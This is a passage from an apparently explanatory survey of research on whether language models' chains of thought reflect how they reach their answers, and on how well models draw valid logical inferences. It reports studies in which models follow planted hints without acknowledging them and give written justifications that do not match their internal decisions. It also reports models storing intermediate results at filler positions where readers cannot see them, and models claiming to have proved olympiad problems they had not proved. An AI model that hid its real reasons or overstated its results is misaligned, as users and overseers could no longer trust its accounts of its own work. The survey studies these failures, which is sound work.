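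1. Cut the chain short. The tester deletes everything after, say, the first sentence and demands an answer. If the model still answers 7.2 percent, it didn't need the rest.
2. Insert an error. The tester changes 24 percent to 20 percent in the chain but not in the question, and the model continues from there. In the published example, it calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent.
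3. Paraphrase the chain. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on the wording as well as the meaning.
4. Replace the chain with filler, such as a row of dots. If accuracy holds up, the model needed the extra computation but not the content of the steps.
5. Plant a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favors 15.6 percent. If the model switches to that answer, the tester checks whether the chain mentions the professor.

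When an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the chain, or it may have read the chain and corrected the mistake using the number in the question, as a good reasoner would.

*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a stricter test of premise-dependence. The test changes one intermediate value, uses a program to compute the answer that now follows, and counts the model as compliant only if it gives that answer. A separate edit preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

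Many studies test only chains that led to correct answers. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this to avoid confusing an inability to solve the problem with a failure to use the chain. But a model may use its steps differently on problems it gets wrong, so these results may not hold for its chains in general.

### The early studies

Lanham and colleagues tried the first four interventions on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which are in the table. The last two columns are rough averages over all possible positions of the cut or error in the chain.

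| Questions | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by a cut | Answers changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Civil service logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The answers depended most on the chain in algebra, where the chain also helped most. The model could answer easy science questions without it. Steps can also affect answers without improving them much. On the logic questions, cutting the chain changed about a quarter of the answers, but the full chain raised accuracy by only one point.

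On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the large model did. In a separate addition test, models relied less on their chains when the sums were easier. A chain that does not affect the answer may therefore show only that the question was easy for that model. Paraphrasing the chain made little difference to accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over answering immediately.

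Earlier in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published a well-known study of hidden influences on a model's chain of thought. They used worked examples in the prompt to bias models toward a particular option, for instance by making (A) the correct answer in every example. The models gave answers that fit the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons for those answers and didn't mention the pattern.

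Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that dots can sometimes replace a chain of thought. They trained a small transformer to decide whether any three pairs of digits in a list add up to zero in both positions, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The transformer solved every problem with dots between the question and the answer, but without them its accuracy was low on the longer lists.

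The trained transformer could use the dots because the puzzle splits into parts that don't depend on one another. The network can add up a different pair at each dot's position, all at the same time. The transformer also needed training on chains that split the puzzle in this way. It didn't learn to use the dots when the chains used the result of one step to choose the next, as people's reasoning often does.

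### Hints in the prompts of reasoning models

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that models that had relied on a hint often acknowledged it less than 20 percent of the time, though much more often in some settings.

A larger test a year later found more disclosure, mostly in the chain of thought, which users may never read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 reasoning models with public weights and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8 percent of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in neither its chain of thought nor its answer. In more than half, the answer gave no sign of the hint.

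When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both the chain of thought and the answer 58.8 percent of the time, but when it suggested using information they shouldn't have had, they usually mentioned it only in the chain of thought.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic classifier rated 69.7 percent of chains faithful and another rated 82.6 percent faithful. Differences of that size between studies may therefore come from the scoring method.

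Hint tests also measure only whether the chain mentions one particular influence, so a model that doesn't mention the professor may still have used every step it wrote. Following the hint isn't always bad reasoning, because a professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer. But the chain is misleading if it presents the answer as coming from the written steps alone.

### Which steps carry the weight

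Later experiments tested the effect of individual sentences. A simple method is to stop the model after each sentence, force it to answer, and see when its answer changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method can miss an important sentence. For example, a model may decide early to convert a number to binary but do the conversion much later. If it is forced to answer right after the decision, it still gets the answer wrong, so the decision appears to have had no effect.

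Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish. For each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They discarded replacements too similar to *S* and compared the final answers:

importance(*S*) = D(answers without *S* ‖ answers with *S*)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose the model answers "19" and "20" equally often without the sentence, but with it answers "19" 90 percent of the time and "20" 10 percent of the time. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

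In their main example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of ending with the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. It later detected that its two results conflicted, rechecked the arithmetic, and found that it had wrongly counted a leading zero. Forcing the model to answer partway through its reasoning did not reveal the importance of the thirteenth sentence.

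Across 20 chains of thought, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence, and sentences that recalled facts or did calculations had less. This is good evidence that some written steps change a model's final answer. But the chains came from one fairly small model working on ten mathematics problems, each of which it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. A chain can make more difference on such problems than on ones the model always gets right.

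*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also found that models often recovered from a tampered chain by expressing doubt about it and returning to a correct line of reasoning. Paraphrasing removed many of these expressions of doubt and, unlike in the 2023 study, lowered accuracy. The wording of a chain can therefore affect a reasoning model's answer even when the chain's mathematical content stays the same.

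Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how many steps have almost no effect on the model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in a step and recorded how much the probability of the original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the step is necessary, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to test whether the step is enough to lead to the answer without them. A step's score is the average size of the two changes.

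If altering a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they aren't, the step's score is the average of the two drops, 0.155. In this example, the model relies on the step mainly when the earlier ones aren't intact. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

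Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps barely affected Nemotron's accuracy, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller model on shortened chains and say this cut the length of its reasoning by 66 percent, but their table shows a drop of one third, from 732 tokens to 488. Accuracy stayed at 88 percent.

"Decorative" may be too strong for some of these steps. Zhao and colleagues' method forces the model to answer early, so a step that helps only later can appear to have no effect. A second check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, yet people consider such checks part of careful reasoning. Other steps are decorative, however. In one example, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

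### Training on the wrong steps

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's intermediate text has to be about the problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The standard search algorithm A* solved each maze and recorded the squares it examined. Because these records follow fixed rules, a program could check every line that a transformer later wrote.

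The researchers trained some transformers on mazes and solutions alone, some with the search records added, and some with shuffled records, so that each maze came with a different maze's record. The table shows how often each group found a legal path in new mazes of the type it had trained on.

| Training material | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | Not reported |
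| Solutions and correct records | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Solutions and swapped records | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The transformers trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were solving, but still did at least as well as the others. Reinforcement learning on correct solutions widened the gap between how often the solutions were correct and how often the records were valid. It raised the success rate of the transformer trained on correct records of cave-like mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

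These results refute the assumption that intermediate text improves answers only by spelling out the right procedure. They don't show that a transformer trained on correct records ignores the records it writes, because the researchers changed the training data, not the records a trained transformer had written. The validity standard is also strict, since one illegal line invalidates a record thousands of tokens long.

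It is also unclear how far the findings apply to commercial models, which learn from varied human text before any such training. Valmeekam and colleagues did get largely similar results when they further trained an existing model with 8 billion weights. Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* accepted that failures found in smaller public models might not occur in the newest commercial ones.

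### Working without written steps

Newer models can use filler without the special training that Pfau and colleagues had to give theirs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that giving Claude Opus 4.5 a string of counting numbers before it had to answer raised its accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45 to 51 percent. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The gain varied with the task, the model and the kind of filler.

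A model may answer better after filler without having used the filler to work on the question. In one test by Baherwani and colleagues, the benefit remained even when they blocked the filler positions from receiving any information about the question. Filler may sometimes help only by changing how the model distributes its attention.

Brauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, short systems of equations with a row of filler before the answer. The filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 percent and Kimi's from 18.4 to 36.4 percent. They then examined the models' activations, the numbers the network computes at each position. When a model had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the researchers could detect both at the filler positions and their sum just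 before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing.

To check whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations at the filler positions from one problem into a second that differed only in an intermediate value. In the systems of equations, this changed the model's answer to the second problem 34.7 percent of the time, and 6.4 percent of the time the model gave the first problem's answer. The first problem's answer also typically rose from about 236th to 15th among the model's candidates. So the model stored and used intermediate results at the positions of the dots, even though the dots mean nothing to a reader.

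### Imitation or an inaccurate report

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from chains of thought that don't affect the answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that "reasoning trace" is a dangerous metaphor because it implies that the text resembles the steps a person would take and shows how the model works. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he thinks models mainly perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text. If he is right, a chain of thought imitates the look of reasoning, and its wording hardly matters as long as it helps the model retrieve something useful.

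Alternatively, the model may draw its inferences in its activations and describe them badly in the chain. An unfaithful chain then wouldn't show that the model hadn't reasoned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) supports separating whether the chain is accurate from whether the model reasoned. It describes an argument that people read text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this.

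The results on idle and swapped steps count against treating a chain as proof of reasoning. They don't rule out inference, because the model still produced the answer somehow. But defenders of language models who appeal to hidden inference need independent evidence of it, just as people who blame failures on performance need independent evidence for their explanation. Brauer and colleagues provide some evidence of hidden inference for short sums and equations, where the intermediate values are hard to explain if the model only retrieved a finished answer, but nobody has shown the same for a long mathematical proof.

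People also give inaccurate accounts of their own thinking. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an outside observer would, and that these explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

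In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to use an external tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from a model's activations before the model had written much of its chain of thought, and sometimes before it had written any. When they altered the activations to push the model toward the other choice, the choice changed in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought then often justified the new choice.

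The human evidence shows that giving a false explanation doesn't rule out an ability to reason, since the shoppers could reason about other things. But they may have picked a pair of stockings without any inference and made up a reason afterward, which is what critics suspect language models of doing.

A chain of thought also differs from the shoppers' explanations because the model writes it before the answer and can use it in producing the answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests thinking aloud as a closer comparison. He notes that it often, but not always, gives some insight into how people reason.

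### When a model needs the written steps

How much a model needs its written steps depends on how hard the task is for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared easy questions that mostly require recall with difficult science questions that require several steps. On the easy questions, they could read the final answer from the model's activations long before its chain of thought revealed it. Stopping the chain once the model had settled on an answer saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the easy questions but only 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy. On both kinds, the model backtracked or announced a realization almost only in chains where its internal estimate of the answer shifted substantially, so these remarks were not merely stylistic.

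Long sequential tasks, such as the cup problem, also need written steps. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots can't replace these steps because the network processes the dots in parallel and they record no results.

Models can answer some multi-step questions without writing out the steps. Redwood Research reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly added uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from Redwood Research, measured this ability on 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, models such as GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. The time people need for questions that models answer at this rate has doubled about every year since 2019.

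A later model may be able to answer a question without the written steps that a current model needs, so its answer could stop depending on the steps it writes. Tests of whether answers depend on written steps are most informative on problems that the tested model can't solve without them. Even on those problems, the steps can influence the answer and still be invalid.

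## Valid inference

An inference is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A conclusion can depend on its premises without following from them in this way. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) uses a narrower definition that logicians often use, which requires this to hold however one interprets the words other than logical ones such as "if", "not", "or" and "must". The step from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A" isn't valid in this narrower sense, because it relies on what "left" and "right" mean. Since validity in this sense doesn't depend on the meanings of ordinary words, testers can replace them with nonsense to prevent a model from using what it knows about the subject.

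### Four patterns

Explanations of valid inference usually start with four patterns built on an "if" sentence. In the table, that sentence is "If the printer is jammed, the red light is on."

| Pattern | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The printer is jammed | The red light is on | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The red light is not on | The printer is not jammed | Yes |
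| Affirming the consequent | The red light is on | The printer is jammed | No |
| Denying the antecedent | The printer is not jammed | The red light is not on | No |

One situation shows that both patterns are invalid. Suppose the light also comes on when the paper runs out, and the printer is out of paper but not jammed. The "if" sentence is still true and the light is on, but both conclusions are false.

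A test that contains only valid patterns can't distinguish a good reasoner from a program that answers "it follows" to everything. That program scores 100 percent on modus ponens and modus tollens and 0 percent on the two invalid patterns, affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent. It scores 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of all four, as does a program that always answers "it doesn't follow" and, on average, one that tosses a coin.

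Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" would also accept all four patterns, because all four are valid on that reading. A tester can check whether a model reads the sentence this way by adding the premise that the light also comes on when the paper runs out. If it does, it should then stop accepting the two invalid patterns, whereas a program that always agrees will still accept them.

### Validity as a by-product

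Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that base models produce valid conclusions only as a by-product of writing plausible text. Base models have gone through pretraining but no later training to follow instructions.

Researchers have found two simple mechanisms inside language models. One selects the name that has appeared only once. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. Given "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,", the first mechanism selects "Sam", because "Ann" has already appeared twice, and the second adds "made dinner". The result is a correct use of modus ponens. If the second premise is "Sam made dinner", the same mechanisms produce "Ann had lunch", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

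Chan and colleagues then gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most completed the large majority of both kinds with the sentence that these mechanisms would produce. A few did so less often on the invalid prompts, but they hadn't detected the fallacy. Their other completions were usually close to the expected sentence, with the wrong tense or with parts of the two events mixed up.

The experiment tested only the models' completions, so it doesn't show that these two mechanisms produced them. A model that read "if" as "if and only if" would give the same completions. In either case, a base model's correct completion of modus ponens is not evidence that it distinguishes valid steps from invalid ones.

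Developers choose high-quality text for pretraining, but Chan and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily favor correct reasoning, because good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain them. A base model that answers a question incorrectly may be continuing the text as such a book would. They accept that the boundary is blurred, since developers often mix worked questions and answers into pretraining, but point out that nobody removes the faulty examples.

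They don't extend the argument to models trained to follow instructions. Developers select training examples for those models because the answers are correct, so a fallacy from such a model counts as a mistake. The four patterns are therefore a fair test of the chatbots people use, though they don't show how a chatbot arrives at the right answers. An ability that arose as a "by-product" can still be a real one.

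### High scores that did not carry over

A model can score well on both valid and invalid problems without having learned to tell them apart by logic. In the best-known demonstration, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, a small masked model released in 2018, on simple logic problems. Each problem consists of facts about Alice, rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and a question about whether another adjective must apply to her. The adjectives have no meaning in these problems, and no problem needs more than six steps.

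Zhang and colleagues first showed that BERT could in principle solve all of these problems. They set its weights by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, and this version made no mistakes. They then trained ordinary copies on problems generated in two ways. In one, a program picked facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. In the other, it first set which adjectives were true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem of this type, but with different frequencies.

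| Trained on | Tested on | No steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Answers first, slightly altered | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

The rules of logic are the same in both sets, so a model that had learned them would have done equally well on both. BERT had learned to use statistical clues, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule never makes a provable conclusion unprovable, so problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true". Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9 percent of those with 38 rules and 92.7 percent of those with 80.

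When the researchers rebalanced the training problems so that the number of rules was no longer a useful clue in most of them, accuracy on six-step problems from the other set rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. But they found it impractical to remove many such clues at once. Some clues follow from logic itself, so better data collection wouldn't remove them.

BERT may have learned some logic, since the copy trained on rules-first problems still got 96 percent of three-step problems right on the other set. Its failure is also weak evidence about reasoning models, because BERT is an older model that had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. The small models in which Ariyani and colleagues found similar shortcuts had to answer the same way.

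### "If", "might" and "must"

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models from 2024 or earlier on the four patterns and on others involving "if", "might" and "must". They wrote 20 versions of each pattern about ordinary subjects and 20 with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". The models gave similar answers to both sets, which suggests they were responding largely to the form of the argument.

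When models had to answer immediately, Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on inference patterns that logicians agree about, with 89.5 percent. The weakest model scored 45.3 percent, where guessing would score 50 percent. Prompting for a chain of thought helped most models and raised Claude 3 Opus from 74.0 to 89.8 percent. A program that always answered "it follows" would have scored far below the best models.

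Almost all of the models nevertheless accepted two plainly invalid inferences. They inferred from "The keys must be upstairs or downstairs" that either the keys must be upstairs or they must be downstairs. They also inferred from "The keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs" that the keys might be in both places at once.

Some models also contradicted themselves. Suppose nobody knows whether Fido the dog is inside or in the garden. Then it seems right to say:

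- Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden.
- It isn't true that he must be in the garden.

It doesn't follow that Fido is inside. Many models answered that it did, but rejected the same argument when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden". They accepted elsewhere that "might not" means the same as "not must", so they should have treated the two arguments alike. Leading models were often still inconsistent when they answered all the relevant questions in one conversation, and the order of the questions made a large difference.

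Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralize. With "must", the argument has the familiar form "A or B, not B, therefore A", which is valid for simple statements. With "might not", it no longer looks like that form. If so, the models would be applying a real pattern of reasoning too widely, which is a different mistake from linking "short distance" with "walk". But they might be recognizing the pattern only from its wording, and these results can't distinguish that from following a rule.

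Even modus ponens has disputed cases. In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that it can fail when its conclusion is itself an "if" sentence. In a case like his, the Lakers are far ahead in a tournament, the Warriors are second, the Celtics have almost no chance, and no other team can win. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will. It is also very likely that the Warriors won't win. By modus ponens, if the Lakers don't win, the Celtics will, but this isn't likely because the Warriors would probably win instead. The models that did best on the undisputed patterns all accepted the inference when they answered immediately, and most still often accepted it when they used a chain of thought.

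The standard of correctness therefore matters. Introductory logic courses treat "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false or Q is true. Contraposition is always valid on that definition, but it fails for some ordinary sentences. "If it's raining, it's not raining hard" can be true, but its contrapositive, "If it's raining hard, it's not raining", is absurd. Most of the models correctly rejected this step, and they would have been marked wrong on a test based on the textbook definition. Holliday and colleagues took their standard from expert writing on human judgments and didn't test people themselves.

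### Human-like fallacies

People make mistakes in logic that follow regular patterns, and stronger models might be expected to make fewer of them. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested this with a theory of human reasoning developed by Philipp Koralus, a member of the team, and Salvador Mascarenhas. One of their examples has two premises:

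- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In an earlier experiment, 60 percent of people agreed that Mary must have an ace. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. The king matches one of them, so they drop the other too early.

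The researchers used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. They measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Among higher-rated models, a larger share of the wrong answers were the predicted fallacies, though the rank correlation was a modest 0.36.

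However, neither the number of human-like fallacies nor overall accuracy was significantly related to the models' ratings. Accuracy averaged 40.6 percent and ranged from 18.6 to 91.7 percent. Because the problems were designed to mislead, these scores are a poor measure of how often models reason badly in general. The newest models in the study are from early 2025, and the reasoning models among them were limited to 2,400 tokens for their chains of thought.

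Reversing the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, including half of those made by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People show the same effect, so a tester who counts sensitivity to order as evidence that a model isn't reasoning would have to count it against people too.

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, and found a case where people usually give the logically invalid answer. In one item, Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", and the lawn has not been mowed. Asked whether it is true, based on what Mary said, that Paul got the money, people answered "no" over 88 percent of the time.

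That answer denies the antecedent, since Mary's sentence doesn't rule out Paul earning the money in some other way. But it is a sensible guess about what she meant. People who offer a reward for mowing the lawn usually mean there will be no reward without mowing.

Other "if" sentences work differently. "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry. When the researchers gave people items like this and told them that John wasn't hungry, 57 percent of the answers were that there was pizza.

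About half of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered according to the textbook meaning of "if" and mostly did not draw either conclusion. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4 Fast, answered as though every "if" meant "if and only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97.2 percent of the items like the one about the lawn, but to 16.7 percent of those like the one about pizza. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 11.1 and 2.8 percent.

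Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well and conversation badly. Gemini scores very poorly on their measure, but avoiding an invalid step, as it did, would be correct on a logic test. Designers of reasoning tests therefore have to specify whether they are testing what a sentence logically implies or what a speaker probably meant, and word the questions so that models and people know which one they are answering.

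### "All", "some" and "no"

Language models have similar trouble with quantifiers, the words that specify how many things a statement covers. In *Immediate Inference*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on inferences from a single premise, such as the step from "No birds are mammals" to "No mammals are birds". They argue that even the strongest models lack a firm grasp of these words and switch between relying on logical structure and relying on surface patterns.

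Some of the evidence for this depends on a choice between two systems of logic. The researchers used the traditional one, which goes back to Aristotle and assumes that the things under discussion exist. Under that assumption, "All S are P" implies "Some S are P" and rules out "No S are P". Modern logic doesn't assume this, so if there are no unicorns, "All unicorns are white" and "No unicorns are white" both count as true.

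In one task, each model had to decide whether a second statement was true, false or undetermined, given that the first was true. OpenAI's o3 scored between 98.8 and 100 percent on eight of the twelve kinds of question and between 22.8 and 38.0 percent on the other four. Those four are the only ones where the traditional answer assumes that the things described exist. Modern logic doesn't make that assumption, so o3's answers look more like a fairly consistent use of modern logic than like confusion. The traditional answers were also reasonable, because the statements were about real classes, such as mammals.

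A similar explanation may apply to the most striking failure in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4 percent overall on a task about rearranging statements, but only 10.0 percent on questions that required recognizing that "No S are P" has no valid contrapositive. Many traditional textbooks give a weaker contrapositive for it, "Some non-P are not non-S", and Gemini's answers may reflect that convention.

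Other errors can't be explained this way. In both systems, "Some S are not P" leaves open whether any S are P, but GPT-4.1 got this right only 14.1 percent of the time.

Jiang and colleagues also claim that these one-premise inferences are the foundation for longer ones, but their training experiment only partly supports this. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on one-premise inferences alone raised its score on them from 39.3 to 91.4 percent and brought small gains on seven other reasoning tests. But its score on syllogisms, which combine two premises, fell from 35.0 to 32.1 percent. The same thing happened with a small Llama model.

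### Proofs with a renamed symbol

Renaming a symbol throughout a problem can't change which conclusions follow from it. Dias-Alexiou, Marrese-Taylor and Matsuo (2025), in *An in-depth human study of the mathematical reasoning abilities*, asked five models to prove two standard theorems of logic, either with the usual arrow for "implies" or with a spade (♠) in its place. The prompt supplied the axioms and stated modus ponens with the same symbol, so a model could derive "Q" from "P ♠ Q" and "P". This directly tests inferential invariance, since the valid steps are the same in both versions.

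When the prompt contained only the axioms the proof needed, Claude 3 Opus, the best of the five models, correctly produced 86.7 percent of the steps in a model proof with the arrow and 72.0 percent with the spade. When the prompt contained all 14 axioms, it produced 66.7 percent with the arrow and 33.3 percent with the spade. The lower scores with the spade suggest that Claude relied partly on having seen such proofs in their usual notation.

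The evidence is limited, however. Each figure is based on at most six attempted proofs, and one of the researchers graded them all alone. A correct proof that took a different approach could also lose marks, because the grader looked for the steps of one particular proof. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current reasoning models would have the same difficulty.

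### Long arguments

A long argument is valid only if every step is, so small error rates compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it gets a 100-step argument right only about 37 percent of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, that figure rises to about 90 percent, so checking earlier steps can matter as much as getting them right at first.

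A model can give the correct final answer without every step being valid. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) gave models true-or-false questions that required up to three uses of modus ponens. Some premises were false in the real world, and others were irrelevant. Models that wrote the correct steps were more likely to reach the correct answer, but a model can also guess correctly. Without special instructions, GPT-4 usually wrote only "True" or "False", and was right 83 percent of the time.

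The two researchers concluded that progress had stalled between December 2023 and August 2024, except for gains from models writing out their steps without being asked. Their tests ended a month before OpenAI released its preview of o1, so the paper's title no longer describes the field.

The most widely discussed test of long arguments is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They gave reasoning models puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty and checked every move with a program. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better than similar models without a chain of thought, but beyond a certain size both failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning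 models began to write less as the puzzles got harder. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help much.

Critics replied that the test measured whether models could write out a long solution without a mistake. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 4,095 for twelve. A model that got 99.9 percent of moves right would finish without error about 88 percent of the time with seven disks, 36 percent with ten and less than 2 percent with twelve. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model is equally reliable on every move. Alex Lawsen, in a comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author, added that the longest solutions wouldn't fit within the models' output limits, and that models could write a short program to produce the moves. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the larger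 river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked wrong for not solving them.

These replies don't explain everything. Models also failed at small river puzzles that have solutions and need far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi puzzles they solved. The Apple team suggested that such puzzles are rarer in training text. If so, familiarity as well as length affected how well the models followed rules, as McCoy and colleagues found with unusual ciphers. The output limit also can't explain why models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, when they still had room to write more. The paper gives good evidence that reasoning models from early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but its title claims more, since a person who loses track somewhere in a thousand moves has still been thinking.

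### Grading proofs

Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test, because a grader can reject an argument that reaches a true conclusion by an invalid step. In *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' answers to that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest that requires full proofs. In the original study, leading reasoning models earned almost none of the available points, although they did well in contests that ask only for a number. They often treated a pattern found in a few small cases as proven, and usually claimed to have solved the problem.

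That result was soon out of date. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. The contest's graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI recruited former medalists to mark its own. Both companies published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. *Proof or Bluff?* graded publicly available models on the same problems and found that even the best fell short of a bronze medal.

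The earlier failures showed that a model can score highly on final answers even when its arguments are invalid. Better models still have this problem, but to a lesser degree, so the failures didn't reveal a permanent limit of systems that predict tokens.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker removes the need to trust a human grader. Lean, the system that mathematicians most often use with language models, takes a theorem and its proof written in a formal language. It checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proven, and rejects any step that is fluent but invalid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the company Harmonic reported gold-medal performance with Lean proofs in 2025.

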